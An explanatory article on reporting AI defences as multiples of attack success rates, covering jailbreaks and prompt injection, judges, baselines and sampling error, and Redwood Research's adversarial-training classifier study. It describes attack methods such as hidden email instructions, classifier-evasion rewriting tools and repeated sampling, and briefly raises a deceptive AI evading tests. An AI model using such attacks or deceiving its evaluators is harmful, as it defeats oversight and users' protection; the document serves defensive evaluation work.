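# Stating the benefit of an AI defence as a multiple: order-of-magnitude claims about attack success rates

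## What it means to say that a defence cuts attacks by a factor of ten

Developers train AI chatbots and assistants to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and to act only on behalf of the user. Attackers try to get round both restrictions. Developers often state the benefit of a defence against these attacks as a multiple, such as a tenfold, fortyfold or thousandfold fall in successful attacks compared with an earlier or rival system. This multiple is a ratio of two measured rates, so it depends on how each rate was measured and on which system was chosen for comparison.

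### The attacks and the defences

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's house, be refused, and then get the instructions by presenting the request as role-play. In a prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in content that the AI system reads, and these make the system act for the attacker instead of the user. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that direct the recipient's email assistant to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

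The meaning of "prompt injection" varies, which matters when comparing figures. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) treat jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection and hidden instructions as "indirect" prompt injection, so a "prompt injection rate" may cover either or both.

The two attacks exploit the same weakness. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved document as one sequence of text, with no separate channel to mark which parts are commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore advises organisations to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a fix. If nobody expects the number of successful attacks to reach zero, people naturally judge a defence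 by how much it reduces that number, which is why they state its benefit as a multiple.

Developers can defend an AI system in three broad ways. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests or to ignore instructions in documents. They can add filters, usually smaller models called classifiers, that read inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. Or they can write rules in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one such rule for ChatGPT. When the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. OpenAI says it does not rely on input filters because well-developed attacks resemble social engineering, and spotting them is about as hard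 as spotting a lie.

Training and filters make an attack less likely to work, while a rule in code can prevent one kind of damage entirely, if the rule has no gaps. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine configurations under an automated attacker that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

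### From two rates to a multiple

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, judged to have succeeded under stated conditions. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful goals and records 30 successes, spread over 25 of the goals. The rate is 3% if counted by attempts and 25% if counted by goals, and both figures are correct. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published rates reflect goals, although the name suggests attempts.

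The fold reduction is the baseline rate divided by the rate with the defence in place, and its base-10 logarithm gives the reduction in orders of magnitude:

fold reduction = baseline rate ÷ defended rate

orders of magnitude = log₁₀(fold reduction)

If 40% of attacks succeed without the defence and 0.4% succeed with it, the defence has cut the success rate by a factor of 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. That is two orders of magnitude, because log₁₀(100) = 2. A fall from 20% to 2% is a tenfold reduction, or one order of magnitude. Halving the rate reduces it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

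Water engineers have long used the same arithmetic, but they start with the levels before and after treatment and calculate the multiple from them. The California State Water Board's *Derivation of Log Removal Values* sets out how much virus a plant must remove to turn sewage into drinking water. The Board divided the highest density it expected in raw sewage, a billion viruses per litre, by the density that keeps the yearly risk of infection at 1 in 10,000, about 0.00000033 per litre. The ratio, rounded up, is 16 orders of magnitude. The parasite *Giardia* requires only 10 because its density in raw sewage is much lower.

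A fold reduction quoted alone omits the attack success rates with and without the defence. A fall from 50% to 5% is tenfold, and so is a fall from 0.05% to 0.005%. Over 10,000 attempts, the first prevents 4,500 successful attacks and the second prevents four or five. The reductions are 45 and 0.045 percentage points, a thousandfold difference.

Medicine has had this problem for decades. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, tells researchers to give both the relative and the absolute effect for any yes-or-no outcome, because doctors and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative one. The guideline adds that the relative effect tends to carry over better from one population to another, since the absolute effect depends on how common the bad outcome was to begin with.

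A defence may not reduce the success rate of all attacks by the same factor, because attackers react. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a defence that combines a hardened prompt with a check on the output. On one model, it cut the success rate of a fixed list of attacks from 34.0% to 9.7%, a 3.5-fold reduction and a drop of 24 percentage points. Against an attacker with ten tries who revised each attempt, the rate fell from 74.3% to 45.0%, which is only a 1.7-fold reduction but a larger drop of 29 points. The ratios alone would suggest that the defence was half as effective against the second attacker, while the differences would suggest that it was slightly more effective. The 45% success rate that remains probably matters more than either measure to a person relying on the system.

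A report can give both success rates, the difference between them and the multiple in one line. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) does this for a hardened prompt, with which injection success fell from 0.61 to 0.14, a drop of 0.47, or about fourfold. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave relative improvements over earlier models but no absolute success rates for the different settings in which the model works.

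### How large a multiple a test can show

Sometimes no attack in the test gets through. The fold reduction is then a division by zero, and an "infinite" improvement is not a finding. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical methods paper, gives the usual remedy, the rule of three: if an event never occurs in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*. Zero successes in 300 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. So the largest fold reduction that a clean result can support is roughly

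baseline rate × *n* ÷ 3

If the baseline success rate is 40%, 300 attempts without a success can show at most a fortyfold reduction. If the baseline is 2%, the same test can show at most a twofold reduction, however good the defence is. To show a hundredfold reduction from 2%, an evaluator would need 15,000 attempts without a success. These figures are optimistic because the formula treats the baseline as known exactly and the attempts as independent, when ten variations on one attack provide less evidence than ten different attacks.

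Bayoumi and colleagues set aside two well-known collections of harmful requests because the undefended models already refused almost everything in them. They write that attack success rates of 0.7% and 2.2% leave "nothing for a defense to improve on".

US drinking-water law has rules for this problem. Under eCFR's *Microbial toolbox options for meeting Cryptosporidium treatment requirements*, a tester who finds no test particles in the filtered water must enter the detection limit in place of zero. The starting concentration may not exceed 10,000 times that limit, so no test can show more than a 10,000-fold reduction. The regulator scores each filter by the worst of three test periods, not the average, and divides the reduction for a single bag or cartridge filter by ten as a safety factor. Under the same rules, an AI developer who measured a thousandfold reduction would have to report a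 hundredfold one.

Even when some attacks succeed, errors in both rates make the ratio uncertain. The 3.5-fold reduction above comes from 102 successes in 300 without the defence and 29 in 300 with it. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 2.4 to 5.1. Bayoumi and colleagues print an interval for each rate but none for the ratio. The CONSORT guideline lists this omission as a common error in medicine too.

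### What "current practice" can mean

The baseline is the system or practice that the defence is compared with. Announcements often describe it loosely as "current practice" or "the existing standard", either of which can mean at least four things. Suppose 2% of prompt injection attempts succeed against an email assistant with its new defence switched on.

| Baseline | Baseline rate | Fold reduction | Orders of magnitude |
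|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without safeguards | 40% | 20 | 1.3 |
| The company's previous version | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| The best rival product | 8% | 4 | 0.6 |
| Staff who approve each action by hand | 80% | 40 | 1.6 |

The assistant is equally safe in every row. Its maker could truthfully advertise anything from 2.5 to 40.

A comparison with the unprotected model isolates what the defence contributes, which engineers want to know, but it may describe a product that nobody was using. The multiple also depends on what counts as "without safeguards". In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), about 16% of a sample of attacks succeeded against a model without any safety training, and about 14% against the same model with ordinary safety training. With classifiers on both input and output, the rate was 0.5%. That is a 32-fold reduction from the first rate and a 28-fold reduction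 from the second, but only a fourfold reduction compared with a system that already had the input classifier.

The previous version is the right baseline for a customer deciding whether to upgrade, though a new version usually changes both the model and the defence, and the multiple combines their effects. A buyer choosing between suppliers needs a comparison with a rival's model, and the multiple depends on which rival is used. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison in which attackers beat Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. The rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, 16.5% for the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the baseline, the improvement is therefore a little under threefold, about eightfold, or tenfold.

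Sometimes a defence replaces a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compared an automatic check on its coding assistant's actions with the people who would otherwise approve them. Each of 1,053 paid testers met one clearly dangerous command during a session. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the automatic check caught 89%, or 6.5 times as many. The share of commands that were missed, which is closer to an attack success rate, fell from 86% to 11%, a nearly eightfold reduction. The human baseline also varied within a session, with testers catching about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

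### What a complete claim states

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers say what a safeguard must achieve, against which threat actors, and on what assumptions. Anyone who states a safeguard's benefit as a multiple needs to specify seven things.

- The baseline needs a name, a version and its settings, together with its own success rate in the same test.
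- The attack distribution is the mix of attacks, goals and attackers over which the rate is an average, and it can swamp everything else: TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% on one set of direct attacks and 3.77% on indirect ones.
- What the attacker knows separates a static attack set, a fixed list that takes no account of the defence, from an adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to beat it; the test protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the attacker the defence's full policy.
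- The attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets before anyone scores the result, and in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks at 150 queries but 66% at the full budget.
- The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, and a change of judge alone moved one average from 96.0% to 2.7% in work by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.
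- The sample size, for the baseline as well as for the defended system, sets the error on the ratio and the largest ratio that the test could have shown.
- The cost in wrongly refused requests belongs in the claim because a system that refuses everything has a success rate of zero; the layered defence that Bayoumi and colleagues tested doubled refusals of harmless requests on one model, from 9.6% to 19.6%.

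A claim about the invented email assistant that includes all of this might read as follows. Attackers who had read a description of the defence made one attempt at each of 3,000 prompt injection goals drawn from emails and web pages. With the defence on, 60 attacks succeeded (2%), compared with 1,200 (40%) for the same model with its safeguards off. Human reviewers judged every case. The defence reduced successful attacks by a factor of 20 (95% interval about 16 to 26), and the share of harmless requests that the assistant refused rose from 1% to 3%.

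## A 2022 text classifier: a thousandfold gain on random inputs, a twofold gain against people

In 2021 and 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built a filter to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. On randomly sampled text, the filter cut the rate of such descriptions roughly a thousandfold, from 2.4% to about 0.002%. Training the filter on attacks as well doubled the time that people with special tools needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26. The experiment is dated, because its models were tiny by the standards of 2026, but few later studies measure both quantities as plainly on the same system.

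### The task and the filter

The system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth that introduced no new injury to any character. Injuries stood in for catastrophic failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes the goal as avoiding even one such failure in deployment while the system still does its ordinary job well. The researchers deliberately chose a task that no simple program can mark, so people had to decide whether a sentence described an injury. An attack was any piece of story that contained an injury and still got past the filter, which is a looser definition than that of a jailbreak.

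The team filtered the story-writing model's output with a classifier instead of retraining the model to avoid injuries. The classifier estimated the probability that each proposed sentence contained an injury. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the software discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

To choose the threshold, the team measured how much filtering harmed the writing. Contractors compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones and picked the better of each pair, so choosing the filtered sentence 50% of the time meant no loss of quality. The team then took the strictest threshold at which they were confident that this share stayed above 48%. This was around 0.002, so the software rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of describing an injury.

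This was strict enough that the filter threw away about a quarter of all harmless sentences. Raters still preferred its output about 49% of the time, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways and the model tried again after each rejection. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to this freedom to reject harmless sentences. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler guessed that a task with fewer good answers would not allow such caution without a real loss of performance.

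### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and adding them to its training data. Redwood did this in three rounds.

Contractors first wrote attacks by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a text if it scored below 5% and they believed it still described an injury. In the next round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these attacks, and people checked whether the new versions still described an injury. In the last round, contractors rewrote existing violent passages with the help of two tools. One highlighted the words that most affected the score. The other suggested plausible replacements for any word, ranked by how much each would lower the score, and the contractors judged which ones kept the description of an injury.

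The rounds produced 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 labelled texts. After each round the team trained a new classifier, removing one ordinary text for each attack they added, so that all four classifiers learned from 166,210 examples. Any difference between them therefore came from the kind of data and not the amount.

### The result on random samples

To measure ordinary reliability, the team collected 100,033 new texts without looking for difficult ones. At least two people labelled each text, and they found injuries in 2,447, or 2.4%. The final classifier missed two of these.

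Turning those misses into a failure rate for the whole system takes one more step. Some story openings lead to injuries far more often than others. On these the software has to draw many sentences before the classifier accepts one, and every draw is another chance for a mistake. The team corrected for this by giving more weight to texts from such openings:

estimated failure rate = Σ(wᵢ × cᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

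The sums run over the texts that the classifier accepted. cᵢ is 1 if text *i* describes an injury and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is 1 divided by the share of sentences that the classifier accepts for text *i*'s opening. A text whose opening has a 5% acceptance rate therefore counts 20 times as much as one whose opening has a 100% acceptance rate.

The final classifier's estimated rate was 0.0022%, or one injury in about 45,000 sentences. Rounding it to 0.002% gives a 1,200-fold reduction from 2.4%, and the unrounded figures give about 1,100. Nearly all of that reduction came from having a filter at all, since the classifier that had seen no attacks in training already achieved 0.0030%.

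| Measurement | Comparison | Before | After | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries in random samples | No filter, then the first classifier | 2.4% | 0.0030% | about 800 |
| Injuries in random samples | First classifier, then the final one | 0.0030% | 0.0022% | 1.4, within error |
| Injuries in random samples | No filter, then the final classifier | 2.4% | 0.0022% | about 1,100 |
| Time to find a failure, with tools | First classifier, then the final one | 13 minutes | 26 minutes | 2 |
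| Time to find a failure, without tools | First classifier, then the final one | 20 minutes | 44 minutes | 2.2 |

The apparent improvement from 0.0030% to 0.0022% is meaningless, since both classifiers missed two texts and differed only in how much weight those texts carried. The thousandfold figure is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the final failure rate runs from zero to 0.0056%, so the true reduction could be as small as about 440-fold or arbitrarily large. The team warned that this interval was probably too narrow, because a sample with so few misses could easily lack a rare, heavily weighted one. They also judged both of the final classifier's misses to be borderline cases of injury.

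### The result against people

For the other measurement, contractors attacked the classifiers with the rewriting tools. Each working day, the team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without revealing which one. The average time per successful attack, calculated as total time spent divided by the number of successes, doubled from 13 minutes against the first classifier to 26 against the final one. In a smaller trial without the tools, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, a factor of 2.2 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.5.

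A contractor with tools could find about 37 failures in an eight-hour day before adversarial training and about 18 after it. That is a reduction of 0.3 orders of magnitude, whereas the filter reduced failures on random text by three orders of magnitude. Both classifiers in this comparison ran behind the same kind of filter, with thresholds set to give equal quality. Nobody timed attacks on the unfiltered model, where any passage with an injury would have counted as a success.

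The doubling may understate the gain a little, because the remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of forty successful attacks, ten per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had beaten. The ratings fell as training progressed, but forty texts and one rater are not much evidence, and team members who used the tools themselves found more severe failures than the contractors had.

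The improvement looked larger on saved attacks. The final classifier caught most of the texts that had beaten earlier versions, and most of the texts that beat it also beat its predecessors. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that training had fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. But an evaluator who tested only saved attacks would have seen most of them stop working and missed how quickly people found replacements.

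### Why the two measurements can diverge

A failure rate on random inputs counts each weakness in proportion to how often ordinary text triggers it. A person searching for a failure cares only about how long it takes to find one, however rare such failures are in ordinary text.

Suppose a filter has 1,000 separate weaknesses, and one of them causes 99.9% of its failures on ordinary text. Repairing that one cuts the random failure rate a thousandfold but leaves an attacker with 999 others. Repairing the other 999 instead would leave an attacker with only one, but would barely reduce the random failure rate. A large gain on either measure therefore implies little about the other.

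Redwood's announcement of the results estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier in random text would mean paying people about $10,000 to label some 30,000 samples. A contractor with Redwood's tools found a failure in 13 minutes, for about $8. The team presented this as a thousandfold saving from its tools, but a reader objected that people without tools would also do far better than random sampling. The later trial confirmed this. Unaided contractors needed only 20 minutes, so almost all of the saving came from having people search for failures deliberately, and the tools contributed a factor of about 1.5.

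Redwood cared about both quantities because, as Ziegler told Filan, they loosely match two ways a deceptive AI system might misbehave after passing its tests. It might wait for a situation that clearly differs from training, which a deliberate search tries to imitate. Or it might fail at random, so rarely that nobody sees a failure until millions of people are using it.

### The debate over the results

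In the online discussion of the announcement, one reader asked whether the project had actually worked. They had always expected filtering to reduce random failures a great deal, and three orders of magnitude struck them as slightly low. They had wanted the effort needed to construct a failure to rise by many orders of magnitude, until an unaided person could not do it at all. Since the effort had only doubled, they were inclined to say the techniques had not substantially increased robustness. They accepted that several doublings might add up to a meaningful gain, but suspected that the first was the easiest. Ten doublings would turn 13 minutes into about 220 hours.

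One author agreed that the team had hoped for more, but argued that the classifier was strong in absolute terms, since an unaided person would probably need several hours to find a clear-cut failure, whereas most machine-learning models break almost at once. The author added that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence, with tools that seemed to make attackers about ten times faster.

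The tenfold figure came from an informal trial with a single contractor, who found one failure every 20 minutes with the word-replacement tool and one in three and a half hours without it. When the team timed more people, the tools made them only about 1.5 times as fast against the first classifier and 1.7 times as fast against the final one. On those numbers, the defence had improved slightly more than the attack. The team still believed the tools helped much more with severe failures, but had not measured this.

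The contractors' times don't resolve the question of absolute strength, because most of their successes were borderline and the author was talking about clear-cut ones. But the times do show that a measure of effort depends heavily on the attacker's tools. An unaided contractor needed 20 minutes to beat the first classifier, and a contractor with tools needed 26 to beat the last. If attackers get better tools while the defender is training the classifier, nearly all of the gain disappears. Later studies that measure a defence by the attacker's time or money have the same problem.

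### The authors' reassessment

The team soon largely agreed with the critic. In August 2022 Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the interview with Filan. A month later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) stated that the announcement's tone had been "too positive" and expressed regret for giving a misleading impression. Adversarial training had neither lowered the random failure rate nor removed severe failures. Using the rewriting tools, one team member had taken about 40 minutes to produce a text that explicitly described a death but that the classifier rated as 0.10% likely to contain an injury. According to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author who later became the organisation's chief executive, has since said that the project "went kind of surprisingly badly".

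The reassessment also cast doubt on the twofold gain. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks made with the tools. Redwood Research suspected that the classifier had largely learned to recognise the style of these attacks, without becoming much better at spotting injuries in other text. If so, the doubling holds for attackers who work like the contractors, and a different approach might not take attackers any longer than before.

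Redwood did not conclude that adversarial training fails in general. The classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks it was trained on, and the instructions rewarded contractors for the lowest possible score rather than the most obvious injury, which pushed them towards borderline cases. The team thought that more frequent retraining, on more severe failures, might have worked better. They also regretted defining injury so broadly, because both the classifier and the people who marked its mistakes had to judge many sentences that a reasonable reader could take either way.

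## How the judge and the scoring rule alone can change a rate many times over

Redwood paid people to decide whether each text described an injury. Most later studies use software as the judge because they produce more responses than people could read. Changing the judge can change a success rate more than most defences do.

In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They used three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. The second, a classifier trained on human choices between pairs of answers, gives each response a risk score and counts any score above 0.5 as a success. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the written instructions of a scoring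 scheme called StrongREJECT. It checks whether the response refuses, then rates how specific and convincing it is.

The widest gap came from attacks that use languages with little training data. Across 150 combinations of request and model, keyword matching recorded 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the Qwen3 judge 4 (2.7%). The highest count is 36 times the lowest, with no defence involved. A developer who switched from keyword matching to the Qwen3 judge between two versions of a product could report that difference as an improvement in the product.

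The researchers read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies gave no help, but they contained no refusal phrase for keyword matching to detect. The other two judges also disagreed with each other. For a method called DeepInception, the classifier recorded no successes, while the Qwen3 judge recorded 56 in 150. The low-resource-language attacks ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the third.

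Disagreement between judges does not show which one is right, since they may define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to check the judges against, and the Qwen3 model also helped to run two of the attacks that it later marked. Given all those translations, 2.7% is much more believable than 96.0%, but it has not been validated.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

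The same study shows how much the success rate depends on the number of tries. On Vicuna, with the Qwen3 judge, a method that keeps rewriting the request succeeded on 64% of goals and DeepInception on 32%. The rewriting method could get up to 25 responses per goal, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception got one. When the team allowed each method at most five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, so rewriting went from twice DeepInception's rate to about a quarter of it. The change also cut the rewriting method from five starting points to one, so the experiment can't show how much of its fall came from having fewer responses and how much from the different search arrangement.

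A further test sent the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. On a single try, none succeeded under any judge. The team then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, at the software's default level of randomness. Keyword matching recorded at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the Qwen3 judge for 50%. Reading the responses by hand gave an informal estimate of about 42%. Some apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

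Repetition did two things here. It exposed real failures that a single try had missed, and it gave each judge 100 chances per request to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes a share *f* of failed responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successful, and a goal counts as a success when any of 50 tries is marked that way, about 39.5% of goals would count as successes even if the model resisted every attack. Success rates in company data also rise with the number of attempts, so a judge that looks accurate on single responses needs to be checked again over the full number of attempts.

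### When two rates can be compared

In a January 2026 paper, Chouldechova and colleagues give a general account of what goes wrong in such comparisons. They argue that a measured success rate estimates an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates how a country will vote. Three choices define that probability: what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals the test draws from, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources.

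Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means that each test measures the probability it is supposed to measure. Larger samples and narrower error bars don't help meet either requirement.

The paper explains coherence with the example of a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one, that is evidence for the new treatment. But if the researchers counted survivors after two years in one group and three years in the other, everyone would reject the comparison, however many patients took part.

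Jailbreak researchers quite often compare success rates that were scored differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one called GCG. The 89% was measured with up to 392 responses per goal, and the 31% with one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures measure different things.

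To find out how much repetition contributed, they reran the experiment on Llama 2 chat models with 100 requests, 49 settings for how the model picks its words, and 49 responses for every combination. On the 13B model, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed steadily as randomness increased. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a given try, but it gave a small chance to others that had practically none before. Even a 5% chance per try gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

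They also took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at high randomness and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model with about as many tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either. Still, anyone who presents a sophisticated jailbreak should show that it works better than repeating the plain request. A developer can make the opposite mistake by comparing a many-try rate for the undefended system with a single-try rate for the defended one.

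### How judge errors limit a multiple

Even if the goals, the attempts and the judge are identical on both sides, the multiple can be badly wrong. Let *p* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is the sum of the two:

observed rate = (true positive rate × *p*) + (false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

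Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Without the defence, half of all attacks succeed, and the measured success rate is 0.95 × 50% + 0.01 × 50% = 48%. The defence then cuts the true success rate to 0.05%, a thousandfold reduction, but the measured rate falls only 46-fold, to 0.95 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 99.95%, or about 1.05%.

About 95% of the remaining "successes" are failed attacks that the judge miscounted. A perfect defence would still show a 1% success rate, a 48-fold reduction, so this test can barely distinguish a thousandfold reduction from a perfect defence. Missed successes distort the ratio much less. If the judge never counted a failed attack as a success but still missed 5% of real successes, both rates would shrink by the same proportion and the multiple would be exactly 1,000.

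| False positive rate | Observed rate without defence | Observed rate with defence | Apparent reduction (truth: 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 0.0475% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 47.5% | 0.057% | about 830 |
| 0.1% | 47.6% | 0.15% | about 320 |
| 1% | 48.0% | 1.05% | 46 |
| 3.9% | 49.5% | 3.9% | 13 |
| 5.8% | 50.4% | 5.8% | 9 |

The last two rows use the error rates of a real judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. The best was JADES, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92% of one set and 95% of the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

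A judge can look well calibrated on an undefended model and still overcount successes on a defended one. On the smaller of Mu's sets, people counted 73 successes in 330 responses. The published accuracy and precision of the JailbreakBench judge imply that it counted 85. But 30 of those 85 were wrong, and they roughly offset the 18 real successes that it missed. If a defence removed every real success, the false positives would remain, with no missed successes to offset them.

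These error rates may not apply to a well-defended system, because it mostly refuses outright and a flat refusal is easier to mark than a vague half-answer. But an evaluator cannot assume this, because error rates vary between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge marks 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. They also cite real results for one jailbreak, where a judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

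*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about automatic judges. Researchers and hired labellers marked 6,642 responses from attacks on four open-weight models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four automatic judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives. That attack samples up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives a judge many chances to produce a false positive. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

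This is consistent with Mu's 92%, because people in the Coin Flip study labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. The judges would surely have done better on an ordinary mixture. But when a defence works and the measured rate is low, only flagged responses contribute to the numerator, so the judges' accuracy on those responses matters most.

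### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from human-labelled responses and publishing a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

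In the example above, the correction turns 1.05% back into 0.05%, but only if the evaluator knows the judge's false positive rate almost exactly. Suppose people checked 1,000 failed attacks and found that the judge had wrongly counted 10 as successes. The 95% interval for its false positive rate then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At the lower end, the corrected success rate is about 0.6% and the reduction is a little under 90-fold. At the upper end, the corrected rate is negative. This evidence is therefore compatible with both a thousandfold reduction and one a tenth as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator is then close to zero. It also warns that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

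*Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied automatic checks on AI agents that handle transactions, points out that the correction breaks down when a judge reports no successes, and that the true rate then has no upper bound without human labels. The rule of three does not provide one, because it assumes that the judge would have recognised a success. If the judge recognises only one in five, 300 attempts without a recorded success are compatible with a true rate of up to 5%, not the 1% that the rule gives. To make this adjustment, an evaluator must have measured how many successes the judge misses.

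When the rate is low, the simplest remedy is probably to have people read every response that the judge flags. In the example, 10,000 attacks on the defended system would produce about 105 flagged responses, of which about five would be real successes. Reading 105 responses is manageable and removes the false positives, but five successes still leave a wide interval around the rate, and people also need to read a sample of the unflagged responses.

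### Reporting only an attack's best settings

Most automated attacks have settings, and their success can depend heavily on them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to the common practice of publishing only one or a few configurations, often the best. They ran an attack called bijection learning in 36 configurations against 100 harmful requests on each of three models, and proposed two measures to publish beside the best rate:

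variant sensitivity measure = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

union coverage = share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeds

Sensitivity is zero when every configuration works equally well and close to one when the best rate is far from the typical rate.

| Model | Best configuration | Mean of 36 | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
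| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeds about five times as often as the average one, but it fails on 19 requests where other configurations succeed. An evaluator who used the best rate for the baseline and an average rate for the defended system would find a fivefold reduction even if the defence had no effect.

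In the full results, the configuration that scores 81% on Mistral-7B scores only 1% on Llama-3.1-8B. An evaluator who tuned the attack on Mistral and reused it unchanged would conclude that Llama is 81 times as robust. Tuning the attack separately for each model gives 81% against 17%, a ratio of just under 5, and union coverage gives a ratio of 2.3. Comparing a model before and after a defence carries the same risk, because the best attack settings for the undefended model may not be the best for the defended one.

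One argument for publishing the best rate is that a competent attacker will use the best settings. Maple and colleagues want to keep that rate as a measure of the strongest single configuration. But they argue that it understates how many requests are vulnerable when used alone, because an attacker can also try several configurations.

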